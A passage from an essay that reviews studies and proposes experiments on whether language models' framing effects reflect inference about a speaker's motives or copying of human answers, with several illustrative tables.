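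Leong's other experiments used written scenarios and found no such flexibility. In one, 439 students rated a basketball player who "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. The framing effect was about the same whether a fellow recruiter had chosen the wording or a computer had picked it at random. In two more, the effect did not detectably change when a torn label on a package of ground beef made it easier or harder for a friend to say "85% lean" or "15% fat".

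Unlike these scenarios, the game had real partners, repetition, feedback and a change of incentives halfway through, so we can't attribute the result to the incentives alone. But a similar game about defaults gave a similar result. Leong reports that Altmann, Falk and Grunewald had one player set the default option for another. The second player accepted the default 90% of the time when the two players' interests were aligned and 58% when they were not.

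### Do language models discount motivated advice?

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted two psychology experiments on motivated advice and added a third that used real advertising.

In the first experiment, two players estimated how many more blue than yellow circles an image contained. The second player had harder images with the same answers, and saw either the first player's advice or, by spying, the first player's real answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates further toward the spied answer than toward the advice, as people do. They also moved further when the players were cooperating than when they were competing, and this difference was larger than in people. Writing out their reasoning first made both models easier to influence in every condition.

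The second experiment is closer to what a framing study needs. Someone recommends a financial product, a property or a medical treatment. The recommender could be anyone from a stranger to a romantic partner, and gains one of four amounts of money if the listener accepts. In the rational model that Wu and colleagues borrowed from Oktar and others, the speaker weighs two rewards:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

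λ is 1 for a perfectly generous speaker and 0 for a perfectly selfish one. Each language model rated how trustworthy each speaker was, how tempting each payment was, and how good the recommended option seemed. Wu and colleagues then checked whether the third rating followed from the first two as the rational model predicts, and whether it resembled people's ratings.

| Models | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
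|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3-70B | 0.79 to 0.91 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Reasoning models: o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 to 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.86 |
| Small models: Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.2-3B, Gemma 3-4B | 0.29 to 0.61 | 0.27 to 0.70 |

The large conversational models clearly took speakers' motives into account, but the correlations don't show that they did so by the right amount. If the rational model gives four speakers influence scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 and a language model gives them 51, 52, 53 and 54, the correlation is still 1. Each model also judged all 16 combinations of speaker and payment in a single conversation, which made the differences between combinations easy to notice. The reasoning models did worse, and DeepSeek-R1's correlation fell from 0.79 when it was the listener to −0.14 when it was advising a listener. All ten models are old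 by late-2026 standards, so their ranking matters less than the method.

The third experiment used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Three models rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the benefit of the deal to the channel. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the rational model ran from −0.01 to 0.19. Adding a request to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 cases, eight of them significantly, but the highest value was only 0.31. The fit was generally worse for long transcripts than for short ones.

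Real advertising may have made the models less vigilant, but the design could also have lowered the correlations. Every segment was a paid promotion, so the incentives probably varied less than in the second experiment, which would weaken the correlations. The transcripts also contained product information that a sensible reader would use but that the rational model leaves out.

### Seeing the motive without acting on it

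Newer models also have trouble acting on what they recognize. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models 24 tasks, such as picking the best of four online listings when one was a scam. GPT-5 acted as an adviser, instructed sometimes to help and sometimes to mislead. Misleading advice lowered the models' success rate by 41 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 20.

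The models could distinguish misleading advice from helpful advice when rating it, but they failed at the later step of making a decision. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the advised action −0.47 on average when the advice was misleading and 0.54 when it was helpful.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured this separation more precisely. They gave models two sources that disagreed, one with a better record than the other, then swapped the records to see whether the model's choice changed. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the more reliable source at least 99% of the time. Swapping the records shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points and Qwen3.8-27B's by zero. GPT-5.4 never misidentified the better source, but its choices shifted by only 6 percentage points.

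A model that passes a comprehension check about the seller's commission may therefore still ignore the commission when it chooses.

### Doubting the claim and discounting the frame

All these studies of language models concern claims that might be false or advice that might be bad. A frame raises a different problem, because "85% survive" stays true whoever writes it. A patient can discount the claim, suspecting that the real figure is lower, or discount only the frame, accepting the figure but ignoring what the choice of words suggested. Wu and colleagues measured how far a recommendation changed a model's opinion, and a model can do well on that measure by doubting the claim without considering its wording.

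Selective truths fall between the two. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues describe an investigator, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. The listener cannot recover the missing fact from that sentence, whereas someone who reads "85% survive" can work out that 15% die. A model's skill at spotting omissions may therefore be weak evidence of how it treats frames.

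Doubting a speaker's figure can have the same effect as discounting the speaker's choice of frame. Suppose a patient thinks a seller's claim that "85% survive" is 60% likely to be accurate, and assumes a typical survival rate of 70% if it isn't. She expects 79% to survive. If the same seller writes "15% die", she may find the figure more believable because it sounds like an admission. If she thinks it is 95% likely to be accurate, she expects 84% to survive. The seller's incentive has made the new treatment look better under the mortality wording, although she inferred nothing about how it compares with the standard one.

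More general suspicion can also reduce the appeal or influence of things that aren't misleading. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which companies added an inferior option to make another look good. Customers who questioned the company's motives could lose interest in its whole product line. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a comparable effect in language models combining estimates from four sources, one of which sometimes reported impossible statistics. Prompts to check the statistics reduced the influence of the impossible ones in some models, but those models also gave less weight to valid statistics. For Claude Opus 4.5, an explicit checklist cut the influence score from 0.67 to 0.28 for the source with impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for the source with valid ones. In Robinson and colleagues' tasks, a warning that the adviser might be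 manipulative recovered 18 points of performance when the advice was misleading, but lowered performance by 16 points when it was helpful.

The table uses invented figures to show how these reactions might change the share of runs in which a model chooses the new treatment.

| Speaker and reaction | After "85% survive" | After "15% die" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
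| Seller, general suspicion | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Seller, model discounts the frame | 66% | 64% | 2 points |
| Seller, model doubts only the favorable figure | 53% | 50% | 3 points |

General suspicion makes the model less willing to choose the treatment under both wordings but doesn't change the gap between them. An experimenter who tested only the survival wording would see a fall from 80% to 60% and might conclude that the model had discounted the wording. The last two rows have nearly the same gap, so the gap alone can't show whether the model discounted the wording or disbelieved the number.

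In *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), simulated users pushed seven models to change their answers, sometimes when the user was right and sometimes when the user was wrong. A model that gives in less often may have become better at telling these cases apart, or it may just resist all pushback more. To separate these two possibilities, the paper converts the rate of giving in for each case to a position on a normal curve, written z. The difference between the two positions measures discrimination, and their average measures overall readiness to give in.

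The method showed that an apparent improvement was mostly a general reluctance to change answers. When the researchers told GPT-6 Luna to revise its answers only on good evidence, it gave in less often both to users who were wrong and to users who were right, and it got no better at telling them apart. With the same instruction, when users claimed authority, Llama 3.3 70B gave in to wrong users 11% of the time, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections, down from 99%.

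For frames, the difference z(gain) − z(loss) measures the effect of the wording, and the average of z(gain) and z(loss) measures general willingness. The adviser's shares of 80% and 50% give a difference of 0.84. If heavy suspicion lowered them to 18% and 4%, the percentage gap would shrink from 30 points to 14, but the difference in z would still be 0.84. The percentage gap would shrink because of the ceiling effect described earlier, here occurring near 0% instead of 100%.

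### The same sentence from different speakers

A usable experiment keeps the true sentence fixed and changes only who wrote it and why. Each prompt describes the advantages and drawbacks of both treatments, then gives the new treatment's result as "85% survive" or "15% die". It adds that an independent auditor confirmed the figure, that the writer knows which treatment is better, and that the writer could have worded the line differently. The last two statements don't apply to the automatic table. Another sentence sets the writer's incentive.

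| Source | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Adviser | The writer earns $1,000 if you choose the treatment that is better for you. |
| Seller of the new treatment | The writer earns $1,000 if you choose the new treatment. |
| Seller of the standard treatment | The writer earns $1,000 if you choose the standard treatment. |
| Opponent | The writer earns $1,000 if you choose the treatment that is worse for you. |
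| Placebo | The writer earns $1,000 if the clinic repaints its waiting room. |
| Automatic table | Software produced this line and words every treatment's result in the same way. |

The first five versions all mention the same payment, so a general reaction to money should affect them equally. The sentence should be placed close to the result, because the models in Wu and colleagues' third experiment did worse with long texts. None of the versions includes a recommendation, because that would give the model something to doubt besides the wording.

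The second seller, who sells the standard treatment, helps distinguish two possible causes of lower estimates with an unchanged gap between them. General suspicion produces that pattern, and so does rational inference. In the first table of this section, the rational patient's estimates fell from 0.70 and 0.28 with the adviser to 0.56 and 0.17 with the seller who also cares about the truth. If that seller were selling the standard treatment instead, the same calculation would give 0.81 after "survive" and 0.42 after "die". A rational reader should therefore like the new treatment less when its own seller describes it and more when its competitor does, whereas a reader who simply distrusts salespeople should like it less in both cases.

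Two checks can show whether the model relies on the survival figure equally from both writers. First, the experimenter asks the model, in separate conversations, how many of 100 patients will survive with the new treatment and how likely the figure is to be accurate. If the model estimates 85 for the adviser and 78 for the seller, the auditor's confirmation hasn't made the two equally credible, and any change in the gap is hard to interpret. But a model could answer 85 every time and still give the seller's figure less weight when it chooses, as Zhang, Jiang and Lu's results suggest. The second check tests for this by changing the figure. If lowering survival from 85% to 75% reduces the model's preference for the new treatment by 25 points when the adviser writes the line and 24 when the seller does, the model is relying on both writers' figures about equally.

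If trust in the number is held constant, a gap of 30 points for the adviser and 5 for the automatic table would point to pragmatic inference. Equal gaps for the adviser and the two sellers would not count against it, because the gap should barely change if a seller still cares about the truth. The opponent gives the most asymmetric test. A reversed gap would be very hard to explain by bias or general suspicion, since neither gives a model a reason to favor a treatment more after reading that 15% of patients die than after reading that 85% survive. If the gap only disappeared, that would fit a reader who sensibly ignored the opponent's wording.

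## Testing whether models copy human answers

Changing the speaker can't rule out imitation, because a model that copies people well enough would discount a seller's wording as people do. Testing for imitation requires situations in which copying people and reasoning about the speaker lead to different answers.

### Recall, habit and learned pragmatics

The imitation account covers at least three claims, and they make different predictions.

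The *recall* hypothesis is that the model recognizes a famous experiment and repeats the answers that usually appear with it. If so, the model should show a framing gap on the disease problem and close variants of it, but not on a new problem.

According to the *habit* account, the model has absorbed a general tendency to gamble when a text mentions losses, perhaps from stories in which desperate people take risks. If so, new problems should also produce a gap. A sentence about a coin toss or a commission shouldn't change the gap, because the tendency depends on the words and not on the speaker. Habit is therefore almost impossible to distinguish from bias by looking at choices, since the two accounts differ more on where the tendency came from than on its effects.

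According to *learned pragmatics*, the model has learned how people respond to wording in different circumstances, including when they discount it. Suppose people's framing gap on some problem is 30 points when the writer is a doctor, 20 when the wording was chosen by coin toss, and 5 when the writer is an opponent. A model might produce similar gaps either by making its own inferences from the wording or by copying people who make them.

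A model that copies human answers should differ from one that makes pragmatic inferences in two cases. The copying model should repeat people's mistakes when they draw the wrong conclusion, and it has no answer to copy when nobody has written down a response.

| Explanation | Famous problem | New problem | New problem with the coin sentence | New problem with a convention that reverses the usual signal |
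|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Gap | No gap | No gap | No gap |
| Habit | Gap | Gap | Gap stays | Gap stays in the usual direction |
| Learned pragmatics | Gap | Gap | Gap shrinks about as much as in people | Depends on how far the learning extends |
| Inference about the speaker | Gap | Gap | Gap shrinks | Gap reverses |

The entry is uncertain because people also learn pragmatics from other people. If a model learned from human text how to interpret speakers, and can do so in situations unlike anything in that text, there is little reason to call its answers copies, and it is more useful to ask how far the skill extends.

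### Famous and new problems

Recall is the easiest form of copying to test, because a model can't recall answers to unfamiliar problems. An experimenter can compare the disease problem with a new one that has the same structure but a different story, different numbers and different sentence patterns. Changing only the story may not be enough, since a model could still recognize the problem from the number 600 and the one-third chance. Chandramouli and Gernand put 600 units at risk in all four of their scenarios, and they note that they couldn't check whether the scenarios were in any model's training data.

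A sharper test edits the famous problem so that the textbook answers are wrong. Under gain wording, the sure option saves exactly 200 people, while the gamble offers a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving exactly 250, so the gamble is better whatever happens. Under loss wording, exactly 400 people die with the sure option, while the gamble offers a one-third chance that exactly 450 die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do, so the sure option is better whatever happens. A careful reader should always take the gamble in the gain version and never in the loss version, producing a framing gap of −100 points. A model that repeats the textbook answers would have a gap of +100.

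Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested recall in gpt-oss-120b by varying both the problem and the prompt. The model answered either the disease problem or an invented one about a logistics failure, and the prompt either named the psychology experiment or presented the problem as a routine task. Some prompts also gave the model a character to play. The table shows the framing gaps.

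| Prompt | Disease problem | Invented problem |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment not named | 2 points | 2 points |
| Experiment named | 62 points | 79 points |
| Experiment named, skeptical character | −32 points | −46 points |

The gap was larger on the invented problem than on the disease problem, so Bose rejects the explanation that the model was recalling the published percentages, which should have produced the opposite pattern. The model may still have learned more generally that framing experiments are supposed to produce cautious choices under gains and risky ones under losses. The skeptical character's results fit this idea. The character was described as comfortable disagreeing with others, so the model may have deliberately defied the expected result, which it could do only if it had learned what to expect. But the character was unusual even when the prompt didn't name the experiment,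 taking the sure option only about half the time, so the description may have affected risk-taking in other ways.

In Bose's conformity experiment, a model did recall a human study. In Solomon Asch's original study, people heard a group give an obviously wrong answer about the length of some lines, and many went along with it. When the prompt named that study and described an agreeable character, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46% of trials with lines but 4% of trials with strings of symbols.

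Naming an experiment in the prompt doesn't always make a model reproduce the textbook result. Bose also tested the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a project because of what it has already cost, and gpt-oss-120b showed essentially no effect even when the prompt named it.

The framing test had only one problem of each kind, so the difference between 62 and 79 points may reflect the particular stories. The 2-point gaps are also hard to interpret because the model took the sure option almost every time under both wordings, which could have hidden a weaker framing effect. Bose proposes a follow-up with incorrect labels. If a framing problem labeled "conformity study" produced no gap, the effect would depend on naming the correct experiment. If the gap appeared under any psychological label, the model would more likely be reacting to being a research subject.

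### Stories in which the effect changes direction

For *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) wrote new scenarios instead of using famous ones. Each had three options: a certain half point, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points. All three are worth half a point on average. A point stood for something different in each scenario, such as territory or market share. Five models answered the gain and loss versions of each scenario 25 times. The table combines their answers and counts only the certain half point as the sure option.

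| Scenario | Sure option, gain | Sure option, loss | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% | 80.8 points |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% | 42.3 points |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% | 30.4 points |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% | 15.2 points |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% | −3.2 points |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% | −5.9 points |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% | −45.6 points |

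Payne argues that models that had only memorized "gamble when losing" would not treat sport and careers so differently. This is a good argument against the idea that the models apply one habit everywhere. The models are also unlikely to be recalling a published experiment, since the scenarios were new.

But the two largest effects may come entirely from differences in the situations described, rather than the wording. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A guaranteed half point could win a tied game but is useless to a team trailing by 15, so a coach might sensibly gamble in the second case. GPT-4o gave almost exactly this reason for its choice. In the career scenario, the loss version describes an industry with widespread layoffs, and the gain version describes growing fields with new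 opportunities. A guaranteed job is worth more during layoffs. A model insensitive to framing could therefore produce a gap of 81 points in one story and −46 in the other.

The border and maritime scenarios are better evidence because both versions of each begin with the same account of another state's forces occupying disputed territory. But the loss version adds that the territory may be permanently lost without action, while the gain version presents the crisis as an opportunity. The gaps of 42 and 30 points suggest that models respond to such descriptions in unfamiliar settings, but these gaps could come from a habit, a bias or an inference about what the writer wants.

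Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 versions written entirely in mathematical notation. When the models could rate the options as equally good, they did so in 98% and 100% of answers, whether the starting point was below zero or at zero. When they had to choose, both chose the certain half point every time. Payne concludes that the framing effect is embedded in language.

The first of these results was close to inevitable, because the notation included the formula V(Δ) = Δ, which means that the value of a change equals its size. That makes the decision maker indifferent to risk by definition, so "equally good" was the correct answer to the problem as stated. The forced choices are more informative, because the models had to break the tie somehow, and starting below zero didn't affect how they did so. Still, none of the three accounts predicts a gap when the problem has no words such as "lose" and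 no speaker who chose them. Testing a version that kept the formula but used ordinary sentences would help to show whether the effect disappeared because the words were missing or because the attitude to risk was stated.

### One model at different stages of training

Another approach is to give the same framing problems to a base model, which has had only pretraining, and to the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions built from it. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so their prompt should look like a document that ends just before the answer. The experimenter can then measure the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B".

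Comparing versions of one model also keeps size constant. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that larger or more advanced models gave more rational answers to questions that reveal biased beliefs, so a difference between unrelated models could come from size rather than training.

If a base model shows a framing effect, later training wasn't needed to create it. That result wouldn't favor imitation over pragmatic inference, because pretraining exposes a model to both the famous experiments and the everyday language from which it could learn pragmatics.

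Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the influence of pretraining from that of finetuning (later training on narrower data, such as instruction tuning). They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, repeating every combination three times with different random seeds, and then measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The result also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had finetuned.

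The framing scores seem to fit this conclusion. They run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means an effect in the expected direction.

| Pretrained model | Average after Tulu-2 | Average after Flan | Original finetuned release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| T5-11B | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

Changing the instruction data barely altered either model's average. However, the original release of T5 with Flan (last column) scored 0.44, four times the 0.11 that Itzhak and colleagues got from the same pretrained model and a sample of the same instructions. To save computing time, they had used about 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and a method that trains a relatively small set of added weights. More extensive finetuning may therefore change the framing effect considerably. Chance also affects the scores, since the three T5 models trained on Flan scored −0.06, 0.09 and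 0.29. The evidence that pretraining determines a model's overall pattern of biases is stronger than the evidence that it determines framing in particular.

Neither set of instructions was designed to train long mathematical reasoning, the kind of training that mattered most in the study by Ge and colleagues. That study used three pairs of gambles. One pair offered an 80% chance of $5,000 or a certain $3,500. The loss version had the same amounts and probabilities, but the money was lost instead of won. The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. Among leading models, choices correlated at more than 0.8 within each group and usually at about 0.6 or less between groups. The reasoning models chose much like an agent that maximizes its average payoff, but the conversational models and the human participants did not. People's choices correlated with that agent's at only 0.14.

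Related open models split in the same way. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grouped with the conversational models, and its mathematics version with the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues found similar splits in Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. For Olmo, they also examined checkpoints from several stages of finetuning. Neither reinforcement learning nor training on preferences between answers made a systematic difference, so they suggest that the two kinds of model diverge in the first stage of finetuning, when developers train them on example answers.

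Olmo's conversational version started from an early checkpoint of its reasoning version, and that checkpoint already behaved much like the payoff-maximizing agent when the prompt stated the odds. Conversational training seems to have partly undone this behavior. A conversational model may therefore depart from calculation because later training changed its behavior, not just because it never learned to calculate.

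### Why people looked less sensitive to frames

Ge and colleagues also report that people were less sensitive to gains and losses than conversational models were. If so, the models can't be faithful copies of people. But the study's consistency score, which rewards choosing an option under gains as often as rejecting it under losses, can't support that conclusion about the usual framing effect. For a single pair, with p as the share choosing the sure option, the score is

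consistency = 1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

The table applies it to the choice between $3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of $5,000.

| Chooser | Sure option, gain | Sure option, loss | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the average payoff | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Cautious with gains, gambles with losses | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure option | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Evenly split group | 50% | 50% | 1 |

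The second chooser gets a perfect score despite showing the most extreme form of the pattern that made the disease problem famous. A model that copied the textbook account of human choice would therefore appear insensitive to frames. A model scores low when it chooses the same option too often under both gains and losses.

The last row matters for the human results because a group that is nearly evenly split in every condition scores well even if nobody in it is consistent. People were much less decisive than the models, and Ge and colleagues' fitted equations describe people's choices between stated losses as close to random. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people have smaller framing gaps than conversational models. The weak correlation between people's and models' choices is better evidence against close imitation, although it comes from only three pairs of gambles.

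### Calculation without a different reading of the speaker

A small framing gap in a reasoning model may only show that the model did the arithmetic. In Ge and colleagues' three pairs, the average payoffs were $33 versus $32.64, $4,000 versus $3,500, and $0.70 versus $0.80. A model can find the higher average in each pair by multiplying amounts by probabilities, whatever it infers about the writer.

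In the disease problem, both options have the same expected value, so the model needs another rule to choose between them. If its rule is to take the certain outcome, as GPT-4o and o3 did in Payne's mathematical problems, it will choose the sure option under both frames. Its framing gap will then be zero, but that result doesn't show how the model interprets a speaker's choice of the word "die".

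Calculating that two options tie may not prevent a large difference between versions when the story gives the model another reason to choose. On Payne's risk scale, the gain and loss versions can differ by at most 2. In the championship game story, they differed by 1.84 for GPT-4o and 1.64 for the reasoning model o3. For Claude Sonnet 4, the difference was 1.80 without extended thinking and 1.68 with it. In the military scenarios, o3 calculated the average payoffs about 85% of the time and still took somewhat more risk in the loss versions. The two versions of each story differed in more than wording, so these figures don't measure framing alone, but they show that reasoning models can calculate a tie and then decide on other grounds. In Bose's experiment, the gap for gpt-oss-120b, another reasoning model, rose from 2 to 62 points when the prompt named the experiment.

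An experimenter can find out what a small gap means by testing the model on a choice that arithmetic can't settle. The medical scenario from earlier sections works if the prompt omits the standard treatment's survival rate and gives the new treatment serious side effects. Suppose a reasoning model has a gap of 1 point on gambles, 25 points on this scenario and 4 points when the prompt supplies the missing rate. The model was probably drawing inferences from the wording in all three cases, but didn't rely on them when it could calculate.

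Switching off a model's reasoning is a less direct alternative. Chandramouli and Gernand did this for Gemini 2.5 Flash but didn't also test it with reasoning on. Even if they had, a larger gap without reasoning would be ambiguous, because the model might also need reasoning to work out what a speaker means. Asking a conversational model for a mathematical explanation is also different from training it to reason. Ge and colleagues found that this request often moved models' choices further from those of the payoff-maximizing agent than a request for a one-sentence explanation did.

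### People and models on the same items

Testing whether a model imitates people requires human answers to the same prompts. If a model's gap on a new problem differs from the 50-point human gap reported in 1981, the difference could come from the wording, the population or the decade. A matched sample of people should receive the placebo, the coin sentence and the changes of speaker as well as the basic problem, so that the experimenter can compare the whole pattern of gaps.

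*Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) shows how to match items on a large scale. Its dataset, WildFrame, contains 1,000 sentences from Amazon reviews, half positive and half negative. GPT-4 extended each sentence with a clause of the opposite tone, so a complaint might end by calling the purchase a useful lesson. Five people and 11 models then judged whether each extended sentence was positive or negative overall.

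Every model's judgments correlated with people's. The correlation was lowest for GPT-3.5, at 0.52, and was 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini. People and every model except GPT-4o changed their judgment more often when a positive clause followed a negative statement than when a negative clause followed a positive one.

These similarities don't show copying, because a model that understood the sentences would agree with people about many of them even if it had never seen a human judgment. The added clauses also contain new information. "I love it" and "I love it, but it's too expensive" describe different experiences, whereas "85% survive" and "15% die" describe the same outcome. The task was also to judge tone, not to choose between options.

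The disagreements are more useful for testing imitation. Lior and colleagues could look for patterns in the cases where all five people agreed and GPT-5-mini differed. If someone loved a product but found it expensive, people tended to call the sentence positive, whereas the model sometimes gave more weight to the complaint. If a sentence described childhood trauma and then mentioned a chance for growth, people sometimes accepted the hopeful ending when the model did not. These patterns rule out a perfect copy of human readers but not an imperfect one, so they show that GPT-5-mini's resemblance to people is limited without showing how it reached its answers.

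A correlation of 0.61 is also hard to judge without knowing how well people agree with each other. An average of five opinions varies a good deal by chance, so even a model that matched the typical reader exactly would score below 1. Splitting a larger human sample in half and correlating the halves would show how high a model could reasonably score.

### Problems that people get wrong

Copying is easiest to distinguish from inference where people's answers differ from a rational listener's. For example, people often neglect how common something is. Suppose only one new treatment in ten is better than the standard one, and doctors write "85% survive" for 80% of the better treatments and 40% of the worse ones. Out of 100 treatments, that wording describes 8 better ones and 36 worse ones, so a rational listener who reads it should conclude that the treatment has an 8 in 44, or 18%, chance of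 being better. Someone who ignored how rare better treatments are would say 67%.

If people average 55% on this item and the model's answer is 52%, it seems to be copying them. If its answer is 20%, it isn't copying them here. One item is weak evidence, so the experimenter should write many, with different base rates and speaking habits, and subtract the rational answer from both the human answer and the model's answer on each. The two differences should rise and fall together across items if the model copies people, but not if it reasons about the speaker and makes unrelated mistakes.

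The prompts shouldn't state the percentages, because a model trained in mathematics could apply Bayes' rule. Both the model and the human participants should instead see a set of past cases, each with a doctor's wording and the eventual comparison. These cases would give the same information in a form that is harder to use in a calculation.

The differences could still be correlated even if models don't copy human answers. If the rational answer leaves out something that sensible readers consider, such as the chance that a doctor made a mistake, people and models may both depart from it for the same good reason. Experimenters can reduce this risk by using simple problems that leave little unstated.

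The coin sentence provides another way to compare models with people. A rational listener would always account for limits on a speaker's choice of words, but people respond to those limits weakly, especially when they meet only one kind of speaker. If a model's gap disappears after it reads about the coin, while a matched human sample keeps most of its gap, the model isn't reproducing the human pattern. A model that keeps as much of its gap as people do might be copying them or ignoring the sentence.

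### A convention that reverses the usual signal

The strongest test uses a reporting convention that is unlikely to appear in the model's training text. Each prompt quotes a medical registry that publishes one line about every new treatment, and explains the registry's convention for writing that line. The line is either "85% survive" or "15% die". The prompt also states that half of new treatments turn out to be better than the standard one. It then asks the model to choose between the new treatment and the standard one, without giving the standard treatment's survival rate.

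| Version | Description of the convention |
|---|---|
| Reversed | Four times out of five, the registry reports deaths for better treatments and survivors for worse ones. |
| Ordinary | Four times out of five, the registry reports survivors for better treatments and deaths for worse ones. |
| Irrelevant | Four times out of five, the registry reports deaths for treatments tested in odd years and survivors for those tested in even years. |
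| None | No description. |

Under the reversed convention, "15% die" raises the chance that the new treatment is better from 50% to 80%, and "85% survive" lowers it to 20%. A reader who draws inferences from the speaker's wording should therefore prefer the treatment after reading about deaths. A model with a fixed tendency to avoid treatments described by their death rates should still prefer it after reading about survivors. The irrelevant convention explains the speaker's wording without making it informative, so it serves the same purpose as the coin toss. The descriptions of the conventions all mention both deaths and survivors, which may weaken the framing effect, but they should weaken it about equally.

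The table gives invented framing gaps for three models. Each gap is the share of answers that choose the new treatment after "85% survive" minus the share after "15% die".

| Model | None | Irrelevant | Ordinary | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers from the speaker's wording | 30 points | 0 points | 40 points | −40 points |
| Has a fixed habit or bias | 30 points | 30 points | 30 points | 30 points |
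| Does both | 30 points | 15 points | 55 points | −25 points |

If the effect of the words themselves (b) and the effect of an inference based on the stated convention (i) add, the experimenter can estimate each of them. The gap is b + i under the ordinary convention and b − i under the reversed one. For the last model, b is (55 − 25)/2, or 15 points, and i is (55 + 25)/2, or 40 points. The irrelevant convention should leave only b, and its gap of 15 points matches the estimate. A large mismatch would suggest that the effects don't add, or that some of the shares are too close to 0% or 100%.

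A reversal might occur because the prompt practically states that wording in terms of deaths indicates a better treatment, and the model follows this as an instruction without inferring anything from a speaker's choice of words. To make that less likely, the experimenter can replace the description with 20 past entries, each showing the full results for both treatments and the line the registry published, so that the model has to infer the convention. The entries should use the two wordings equally often so that neither becomes more familiar.

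Reversing the gap also shows only that a model can use a new convention, not that inference causes its gap in ordinary prompts. Comparing the first two columns of the table helps test whether it does. For the model that does both, an irrelevant explanation of the wording cuts the gap from 30 points to 15, which suggests that about half of the original gap came from the model assuming that the wording meant something.

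If the gap doesn't reverse, the experimenter should use the listener task to check what the model inferred before concluding that it copies human answers. A habit or a bias may be responsible if the model's estimates of the standard treatment's survival rate reverse but its choices don't. If neither reverses, the model may have missed the convention, particularly in the version with examples.

People should take the test too. They may find it hard to treat deaths as good news, so their gap might shrink without reversing. In that case, a complete reversal in a model's gap would be difficult to explain as copying, while a partial change like people's wouldn't show whether the model was copying.

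The same idea works for gambles, where nobody has established what a speaker's choice of "saved" or "die" normally implies about the two programs. The prompt can provide that link by describing an agency that usually words both programs as deaths when its review favored the sure program, and as lives saved when it favored the gamble. A model that uses this information should choose the sure option more often under "die", the opposite of the 1981 result. The design also suits reasoning models, whose gaps are often near zero. When both programs have the same average number of survivors, the agency's opinion gives the model a reason to prefer one, so there can be a gap in either direction.
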